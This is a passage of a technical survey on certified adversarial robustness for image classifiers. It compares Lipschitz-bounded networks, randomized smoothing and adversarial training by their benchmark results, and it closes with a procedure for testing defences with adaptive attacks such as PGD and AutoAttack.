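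Generated images are the usual way to get more data. According to Brau and colleagues, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) found that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024) reported gains of up to eight percentage points. However, Prach and Lampert say the second project filtered its generated images with a model trained on 940 million images, so the gain does not come from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added two million generated images, which raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%.

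Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million generated images without enlarging the network, and found that the gains from adding more images eventually diminished. They estimated that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, would need at least 10³¹ training images for a typical test image to have one within a distance of about 1.

Adversarial training seems to face a similar limit. Brau and colleagues report that its best CIFAR-10 result took 300 million generated images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted trend predicts that reaching its ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

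### The law of robustness

The size of the network may also limit how smoothly it can fit the data. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a function with a moderate Lipschitz constant needs at least about n·d parameters to fit n noisy examples with d values each. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters can be enough.

Their proof assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Gaussian data, for example, have this property. The probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches the noise in all the labels is then only about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constants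 and logarithms.

For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, but the fully connected network that certified almost all of its training images at radius 1 had only about 70 million parameters. So n·d is not a reliable minimum size for a real network, although this result does not contradict the theorem, which leaves out constant factors and assumes noisy labels and isoperimetry. Images also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Prach and Lampert used the distances between CIFAR-10 images to estimate an effective dimension of about 28, which would reduce n·d to 1.4 million.

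*A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu et al., 2023) removes the assumption about how the data are distributed and proves that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), however many parameters the network has. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072 values per image, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so this bound barely constrains L in practice.

These laws concern the training data, while certified accuracy depends on new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied the connection, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. Suppose that a function has squared error E on the training data, that the noise in the labels has variance σ², and that an attacker can move each input by ρ. The attack changes the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√E + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an expected error below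 σ². The expected error under attack on new data therefore exceeds the training error under attack by at least

σ² − (√E + Lρ)².

For σ² = 0.25, E = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.16. A smooth function that fits label noise can therefore look much more robust in training than it is on new data.

More and colleagues then derived a lower bound on L. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound again grew like n^(1/d). For only those functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depended on ρ, and for a fixed ρ it levels off as the dataset grows, at 3 in the example above. The bound from Wu and colleagues applies to the same functions and keeps growing, so the dependence on ρ may come from the method of proof. More and colleagues ran no experiments and used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Their bounds do not involve the number of parameters,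 so a designer cannot use them to work out how large a network must be to certify new images.

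## How much accuracy can be certified, and at what cost

LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network, classifies 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, it classifies 57.0% correctly and certifies 41.2%. These appear to be the best published results for a 1-Lipschitz network as of December 2026.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

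Unprotected networks are more accurate on the same data. Qian and Wegman's ordinary network reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10, and a standard ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, reaches roughly 76% on ImageNet. But the certified accuracy of such networks is effectively zero, because their Lipschitz bounds are often in the millions.

The table gives Euclidean-norm results for 1-Lipschitz and Lipschitz-bounded networks. Most of the older networks are named after their layers. LiResNet is a residual network whose training penalises an estimate of its Lipschitz constant. "Generated" means that the training data included images from a diffusion model.

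| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 36/255 | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC (2021) | 27 million | 36/255 | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (2022) | 136 million | 36/255 | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL (2022) | 236 million | 36/255 | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 36/255 | 81.0% | 69.8% |
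| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
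| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu et al. and Lai et al. collected most of the older figures from the original papers, so the networks differ in training time as well as design. Differences in accuracy of less than a percentage point mean little. The table leaves out SLL because its published certificates relied on the faulty code described earlier.

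For networks trained without generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 12 percentage points between 2021 and 2026, and ordinary accuracy rose by about 10. The gap between the two fell only slightly, from 13.2 points to 11.8, so most of the gain in certified accuracy came from classifying more images correctly. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where LipNeXt certifies 72% of its correct predictions at 36/255, compared with 88% for the best CIFAR-10 network.

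### Small radii and large radii

Which network has the highest certified accuracy can depend on the radius. This table compares AOL with two sizes of LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, all trained without generated images.

| Radius | AOL, 136 million | LipNeXt, 64 million | LipNeXt, 256 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 71.6% | 81.5% | 85.0% |
| 36/255 | 64.0% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| 72/255 | 56.4% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
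| 108/255 | 49.0% | 45.9% | 43.3% |

AOL certifies the most images at 108/255, but it misclassifies over a quarter of the test set before any attack. At that radius, it certifies 68% of the images it classifies correctly, while the larger LipNeXt certifies 51% of its own. The loss probably explains more of this than the layer does, since training with a larger offset or temperature widens margins but lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, AOL certifies fewer images at 108/255 than the larger LipNeXt (20.7% versus 22.2%).

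Someone who knows which radius matters can tune the loss for it. For when the radius isn't known, *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing the setting at which the network is calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The Lipschitz bound L varies during training. After each epoch, the method uses held-out images to find the temperature T that would best calibrate the network's probabilities, then replaces L with L/T. For example, if the network is overconfident and T is 1.25, a bound of 40 becomes 32. Training settles where T is 1, because L then stops changing.

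Raising the Lipschitz bound L without changing the loss has the same effect as lowering the loss's temperature, so choosing L by calibration also sets the temperature. This rule has to be applied during training, because rescaling a trained network's scores gives a different answer. In one experiment, networks trained with a bound of about 32 were the best calibrated, but an already trained 1-Lipschitz network needed its scores multiplied by only 1.85. That multiplication calibrated its probabilities without changing any certified radius. Calibration is a reasonable default, but the calibrated network may not certify the most images at the radius a user cares about.

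### What size and data added

LipNeXt's main advantage over BRONet is that it can be scaled up. At similar sizes, it is only moderately better. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, trained without generated images, has a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, against 70.6% for a BRONet with 68 million. The gap is larger on Tiny ImageNet, 32.0% against 29.0%.

Hu and colleagues measured how certified accuracy grows with network size on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at radius 1. Keeping the depth at 32 blocks, they widened the network from 1,024 channels to 4,096, which raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 16 blocks to 32 added 1.5 points, going to 64 added another 0.7, and going to 128 added nothing. With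 the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, but every depth tested from 8 blocks to 128 came within 1.4 points of it.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. If each further doubling also added 0.9 points, certifying half of the test images at 36/255 would take about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion parameters. This extrapolation rests on only two networks, but it suggests that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to raise certified accuracy.

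On CIFAR-10, adding training data helps more than adding parameters. Quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0 points, while adding generated images to the larger network's training data raised it by 6.0. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. BRONet, trained with two million generated images, comes within half a point of a LipNeXt more than twenty times its size, and it slightly beats the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which has a certified accuracy of 40.3%. Nobody has reported an ImageNet LipNeXt trained with generated images.

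*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) observed that the best Lipschitz-bounded networks of the time tended to underfit, so the main difficulty was adding useful capacity. The more recent LipNeXt has enough capacity to overfit CIFAR-10, but its performance on ImageNet still improves with model size.

Individual design changes contribute little by comparison. When Lai and colleagues turned LiResNet into BRONet on ImageNet, without generated images, most of the gain in certified accuracy at 36/255 came from the annealing loss. Adding a length-preserving pooling step and then replacing the penalised convolutions with orthonormal BRO layers each added 0.5 points. In LipNeXt, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.7% with the MaxMin activation, 72.5% with an activation that takes the absolute value of every channel, and 73.2% with one that does so for three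 quarters of the channels.

### Seven layers on the same budget

Published results make it hard to tell whether a layer is good or its designers just trained a larger network for longer. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) put seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional network, with the same loss and optimiser, and trained each version for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination.

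The table shows the certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best size of each. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than the other three datasets. The last column compares the time per epoch with that of an ordinary convolution.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% | About three times as long |
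| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% | Slightly longer |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | Not tested | Much longer |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% | Similar when small |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% | Similar when small |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% | Much longer |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% | Much longer |

The medium-sized networks usually did best, because the largest ones completed fewer epochs in 24 hours. BCOP, Cayley and LOT also need far more memory as the network widens, and the largest LOT network did not fit on an 80-gigabyte processor.

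Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall. They suggest SOC if time and computing power are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP if predictions must be fast, since both run as quickly as an ordinary convolution after training. However, CPL is sensitive to how its weights are initialized, and one of its CIFAR-100 networks failed with numerical errors.

The results only partly support the case for exact orthonormality. CPL does not preserve length exactly, yet it beat two fully orthonormal layers, BCOP and Cayley, on all four datasets. The researchers found no sign of vanishing gradients in layers that can shrink their inputs. Layers with a direct path from input to output (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better, as did layers that start training as the identity (AOL and LOT). In networks of this depth, letting the signal pass through easily may matter more than preserving its length exactly.

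The differences were smaller in a later test, in which Lai and colleagues swapped layers within LiResNet and trained with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, but convolutions with only a penalty on their Lipschitz constant reached 78.1%, and Cayley, which came last on CIFAR-10 in the earlier comparison, reached 77.7%. The later test was less controlled, because memory limits allowed only two LOT layers and six Cayley layers, compared with twelve for BRO. Its results therefore probably understate what LOT and Cayley can do.

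Faster code has also made some of the training times in the table out of date. The Orthogonium library by Boissin and colleagues includes a generalised version of BCOP that takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution when training on ImageNet with a batch size of 256. Its version of SOC uses three or four terms of the series instead of six, and computes the combined kernel only once after each weight update, so the extra work no longer grows with batch size.

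### Training and prediction costs

One day of training on one processor is enough to produce a useful CIFAR-10 network. The SOC network that Prach and colleagues trained this way reaches 66.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, about seven percentage points below the best LipNeXt network trained without generated images.

ImageNet takes much more. Hu and colleagues give these training times on a machine with eight H100 processors:

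| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

Lai and colleagues trained BRONet for 400 epochs, which at this speed takes 70 hours, or 560 processor-hours. Training the larger LipNeXt for the same number of epochs would take about 950 processor-hours. LipNeXt is fast for its size partly because it trains with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet occasionally overflowed at that precision and had to use 32-bit numbers.

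Computing a certificate still adds almost no work at prediction time, but the prediction itself takes more computation in a larger network. On ImageNet, moving from BRONet to the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt raises certified accuracy by half a point and ordinary accuracy by nearly five points, but uses more than twenty times as many parameters on every image.

### Randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to certification in the Euclidean norm. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

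The two are closely related. Suppose that a program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image, and let p be the probability that the base classifier then answers with a given class. If the image moves a short distance, the old and new clouds of noisy copies still overlap heavily, so p cannot change much. The precise statement uses the function Ψ⁻¹, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. Brau and colleagues explain that Ψ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. The scores of two classes can therefore approach each other at a rate of at most 2/σ, and the certified radius is

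(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes the images harder to recognise.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates them by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius rises only to about 1.91. Large radii therefore need a huge number of passes, even when every copy gets the same answer.

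Hu and colleagues report that randomised smoothing usually requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%. Over 10,000 images, that could mean up to ten false certificates on average.

In return, smoothing can use the most accurate classifiers available, which has given it a large lead in certified accuracy on ImageNet. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each noisy copy before passing it to a standard pretrained classifier. This certified 71% of ImageNet test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Those images are also certified at the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

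The choice between smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded weights depends on how the network will be used. Smoothing certifies far more predictions on ImageNet, so it suits uses where a few predictions matter a great deal and each can take seconds or minutes. A system that has to certify camera images as they arrive rarely has time for the thousands of passes that smoothing needs for each one.

### Adversarial training

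Adversarial training gives higher accuracy under attack than any Lipschitz-bounded network can certify, but it doesn't prove that the network's predictions are robust. Its best-known CIFAR-10 results are in the maximum norm, where Brau and colleagues give the current record as 74% at a radius of 8/255. That figure doesn't show how adversarial training compares with LipNeXt, because LipNeXt's certificates are Euclidean.

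Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) provide a fairer comparison in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which also used generated images for training. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept about 85% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean radius of 128/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is lower even at smaller radii, with 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on true robustness, so overly cautious certificates may explain part of this difference. Lai and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of a 37-million-parameter BRONet trained without generated images, as well as its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

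| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.4% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 108/255 | 12.3% | 27.5% |

At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy is six or seven points below accuracy under attack. At 108/255 the gap is 15 to 22 points, so certified accuracy at large radii may seriously understate how robust these networks are. Even so, BRONet's 62.6% accuracy under attack at 108/255 is far below the 85% that adversarial training reached at a larger radius. Training on generated images would close some of that difference, since it raises the certified accuracy of a larger BRONet by 12 points at 108/255, but the constraint on the weights probably also explains part of it.

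## Testing the defence with adaptive attacks

Attacks are worth running even though none can succeed inside a valid certified radius. For networks with soft constraints, they usually provide the only evidence of robustness. For certified networks, they test the inputs that have no certificate. They can also expose programming errors, because a single success inside a certified radius proves the certificate is wrong.

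### How an attack searches

Most strong attacks take many small steps. At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common one, computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. If the total perturbation exceeds the budget, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. The fast gradient sign method, by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes only one step.

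Adapting an attack to a Lipschitz-bounded network is fairly simple, because the whole defence is in the weights and the attacker can compute gradients through them. The attacker mainly has to choose a suitable loss.

An attacker may also target the certificate. A perturbation of length d can lower the margin by at most √2·L·d, so it shrinks the certified radius by at most d. An image with a certified radius of 0.354 therefore keeps a radius of at least 0.141 after any perturbation of length up to 0.213. A larger perturbation may turn a certified prediction into "not certified". A still larger one may produce a wrong prediction with a large certified radius, so an image with a certificate may still have been tampered with.

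### The Parseval experiments

Cisse and colleagues tested their Parseval networks with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. They used wide residual networks, with 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 layers for SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. One version had only the near-orthonormal weights, while the full Parseval version also replaced the sums in residual blocks with weighted averages. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained a second set of networks adversarially, replacing half of each batch with images from the same attack.

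The experiments measured the size of a perturbation δ to an image x by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖). At a ratio of 40, the perturbation's norm is 1% of the image's, which shifts each pixel value by around one brightness step. At 33, it is 2.2%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Network | No attack | Ratio 50 | Ratio 45 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
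| CIFAR-10, standard | Ordinary | 95.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| | Orthonormal only | 95.8 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 78.8 | 61.4 |
| | Parseval | 96.3 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Ordinary | 95.5 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| | Orthonormal only | 95.6 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 85.2 |
| | Parseval | 96.1 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | Ordinary | 79.7 | 65.8 | 57.3 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
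| | Orthonormal only | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| | Parseval | 80.7 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Ordinary | 79.2 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| | Orthonormal only | 80.3 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| | Parseval | 80.2 | 73.4 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |
| SVHN, standard | Ordinary | 98.4 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.1 |
| | Orthonormal only | 97.9 | 97.6 | 96.4 | 93.7 | 89.1 |
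| | Parseval | 98.1 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 88.5 |

With standard training and a ratio of 40, the full Parseval design raised accuracy from 44.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.6% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10. Orthonormal weights alone gave half of the gain on CIFAR-100 and less than half on CIFAR-10. At a ratio of 33, networks with only orthonormal weights did worse than ordinary ones on both datasets, so the design's weighted averages mattered a lot.

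Parseval networks did better than adversarial training at the two smallest perturbation sizes but worse at the two largest. Combining the methods gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, the adversarially trained Parseval network reached 39.6% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary network trained the same way. It also did slightly worse than the Parseval network without adversarial training, although the paper recommends the combination for large perturbations.

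These experiments provide little evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. The main results all come from a one-step attack. This also favours the adversarially trained networks, which had seen the same kind of perturbation in training. The paper gives no robustness certificates. Only weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, limits the last layer, so the network as a whole has no fixed Lipschitz bound.

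The attack was also poorly suited to the constraint, which limits Euclidean distances. Let g be the gradient of the loss and n the number of input values. A step of Euclidean length r along g raises the loss by about r‖g‖. A step of the same length along the signs of g raises it by about r/√n times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The second increase is about 80% of the first if the entries of g follow a bell curve, and less if a few entries are much larger than the rest.

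### An iterated attack on Parseval networks

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained their own Parseval network on SVHN, with the same 16-layer architecture, and ran 100 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works directly on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score. The column headings give the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
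|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The Parseval network did slightly worse than plain weight decay at every size. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that batch normalisation cancels the constraint. If training halves a layer's weights, the spread of the layer's outputs also halves, but batch normalisation divides by that spread, so the normalised outputs stay the same. Lipschitz-margin training avoids this by including batch normalisation in its Lipschitz bound, and it also widens the margins. A Parseval network without batch normalisation might have done better in this test.

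The one-step attack had made the same architecture look far more robust. An SVHN image with pixel values around 0.45 has a Euclidean length of about 25, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 33 allows a perturbation of about 0.56. At that ratio, the Parseval network of Cisse and colleagues kept 88.5% accuracy under the one-step attack, while the retrained one kept 17.9% under the iterated attack with a perturbation of 0.5. Ordinary networks kept 88.1% under the one-step attack and 21.0% under the iterated one. The two groups trained their networks separately, but most of the difference must come from the attack.

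### Networks with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate on unperturbed images. One had capped singular values and a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the other had only weight decay and a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square distances, and with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs they correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. In attacks on 2,000 test images, the first network stayed accurate under larger perturbations. Before the attacks, it gave the correct class a lower probability than the second network did, but this probability fell slowly as the perturbation grew, while the second network's dropped sharply.

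The comparison is more informative than most because the two networks have matching ordinary accuracy. However, it covers only this pair, and they were also trained with different optimisers.

Qian and Wegman studied how accuracy depends on the attacker's effort. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on their norm-limited networks, on the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released, and on a norm-limited network with adversarial training. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm to 3 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

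| Iterations | MNIST, adversarial | MNIST, norm-limited | MNIST, both | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, norm-limited | CIFAR-10, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 87.1% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 20.8% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 9.0% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
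| 100,000 | 9.8% | 20.1% | 24.4% | – | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% | 24.4% | – | – | – |

On MNIST, adversarial training alone appeared much more robust than the other method alone after 100 attack iterations, but less robust after 10,000. For one handwritten 0, the perturbation that the attack found to get the answer 5 had length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and only 2.1 after 10,000. The comparison puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because Mądry and colleagues had trained those networks against maximum-norm perturbations.

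Qian and Wegman attribute their networks' steady accuracy under more attack iterations to the Lipschitz guarantee, but the guarantee cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result. Their certified radius is half the margin, and the average margin was 0.34, so the average certified radius was about 0.17. Certifying a radius of 1.5 would require a margin of 3. More likely, gradients in a smooth network lead the attack to its best result quickly, so further iterations add little. The accuracy itself is also unimpressive, since a network that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would keep 10% accuracy under any attack.

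Removing the limit on the weights raised the MNIST network's average margin from 2.8 to 68.3 but reduced its accuracy under an attack of 1,000 iterations from 20.3% to zero.

Li and colleagues measured certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD on the same networks, including two that they downloaded from Qian and Wegman. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 36/255:

| Network | No attack | Certified | Under PGD |
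|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, orthonormal | 62.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| BCOP, small | 64.5% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| BCOP, large | 72.2% | 58.3% | 64.1% |
| Norm-limited | 79.2% | 44.5% | 72.1% |
| Norm-limited, adversarial training | 77.2% | 31.4% | 71.9% |

The true robust accuracy of the large BCOP network lies between 58.3% and 64.1%, and that of the first norm-limited network between 44.5% and 72.1%. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. The BCOP network has the higher guaranteed robust accuracy, which makes it the better choice for someone who needs certificates.

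Iterating the attack made almost no difference to these networks' accuracy. The large BCOP network kept 64.2% accuracy under a one-step attack and 64.1% under the iterative PGD attack. This suggests that the gradient's direction changes little within such a small radius.

### Masked gradients

An attack can fail because the gradient gives it no useful direction, even though adversarial perturbations exist. This is called gradient masking, and it has made many weak defences look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such failures less likely, and tested it on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. All but one of the networks had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

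The scale of the scores is a common cause. With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇F_y + Σ p_j∇F_j,

where p_y is the true class's softmax probability and the sum covers the other classes j. Suppose the scores are 1,200, 700 and 100, and the first class is correct. The other classes' probabilities are so small that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds them to zero. It rounds p_y to 1, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the attack cannot move. Dividing the scores by 1,000 would leave every prediction unchanged and restore the gradient.

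A 1-Lipschitz network often has the opposite problem, because its scores are close together. For scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, softmax gives the two wrong classes probabilities of 0.31 and 0.17. About a third of the weight on the wrong classes then goes to the lower-scoring one, although the attacker needs only one of them to overtake the correct class.

AutoAttack's alternative is the difference of logits ratio,

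−(F_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For this example, the ratio is −0.5/1.1, or about −0.45, and multiplying the scores by 1,000 does not change it. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under the attack with cross-entropy and 0% under the attack with a version of this ratio.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

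- A version of PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls and then continues from the best point found.
- The same search with a targeted form of the ratio, run separately for up to nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again for up to nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

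Trying different target classes matters because the class with the second-highest score may not be the easiest to reach. In the earlier example with separate Lipschitz constants, "truck" had the lowest score but the smallest guaranteed distance.

Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can reveal gradient masking. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, it cut accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient-based attack cut it only to 32.3% and FAB did not lower it at all. A small advantage is weaker evidence of masking, since Square Attack also beat the gradient-based attacks by about two percentage points on the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues.

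Orthonormal networks should be less prone to masking. If every layer preserves the gradient's length, the gradient of the gap between two scores always has length √2, so it cannot vanish. Li and colleagues also tried two attacks that use only the predicted class, on the first 100 test images. The stronger attack lowered the large BCOP network's accuracy from 78.4% to 71.0%, a drop similar to PGD's on the full test set, and the other had no effect. Neither result suggests masking, although 100 images is a small sample.

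### AutoAttack and the faulty SLL certificates

Araujo and colleagues ran AutoAttack on networks of SLL layers. The original code for these layers broke the Lipschitz bound. The table gives results for their largest CIFAR-10 network. The corrected certificates come from later networks, which were trained with the original formula and evaluated with the valid one.

| Radius | Published certified accuracy | Corrected certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
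|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 65.8% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 72/255 | 58.4% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| 108/255 | 51.3% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 21.5% | 39.4% |

Accuracy under attack exceeded the published certified accuracy by 4.5, 7.0, 8.9 and 12.1 points. The paper's text gives differences of up to 4.5, 9.6, 14.1 and 21.7 points, which do not match its tables. With the corrected certificates, the differences are roughly 5.7, 9.6, 12.9 and 17.9 points, though AutoAttack ran only on the original layers.

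Comparing accuracy under attack with certified accuracy therefore did not reveal the error. A sound certifier always passes this check, but a faulty one can pass it too. Other researchers found the error in the code rather than through an attack.

### A test procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons.

1. Attack the finished network in the same norm as the certificate, at several radii. Include radii too large to certify.
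2. Use a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, such as the difference of logits ratio. The plain gap between the true class and one rival also works if the attack normalises its gradients.
3. Target each wrong class separately, or the highest-scoring ones if there are many. Start from several random points and keep adding iterations and restarts until accuracy stops falling. In the CIFAR-10 test by Qian and Wegman, ten runs of 1,000 iterations broke slightly more images of the adversarially trained network than one run of 10,000.
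4. Add an attack that uses no gradients.
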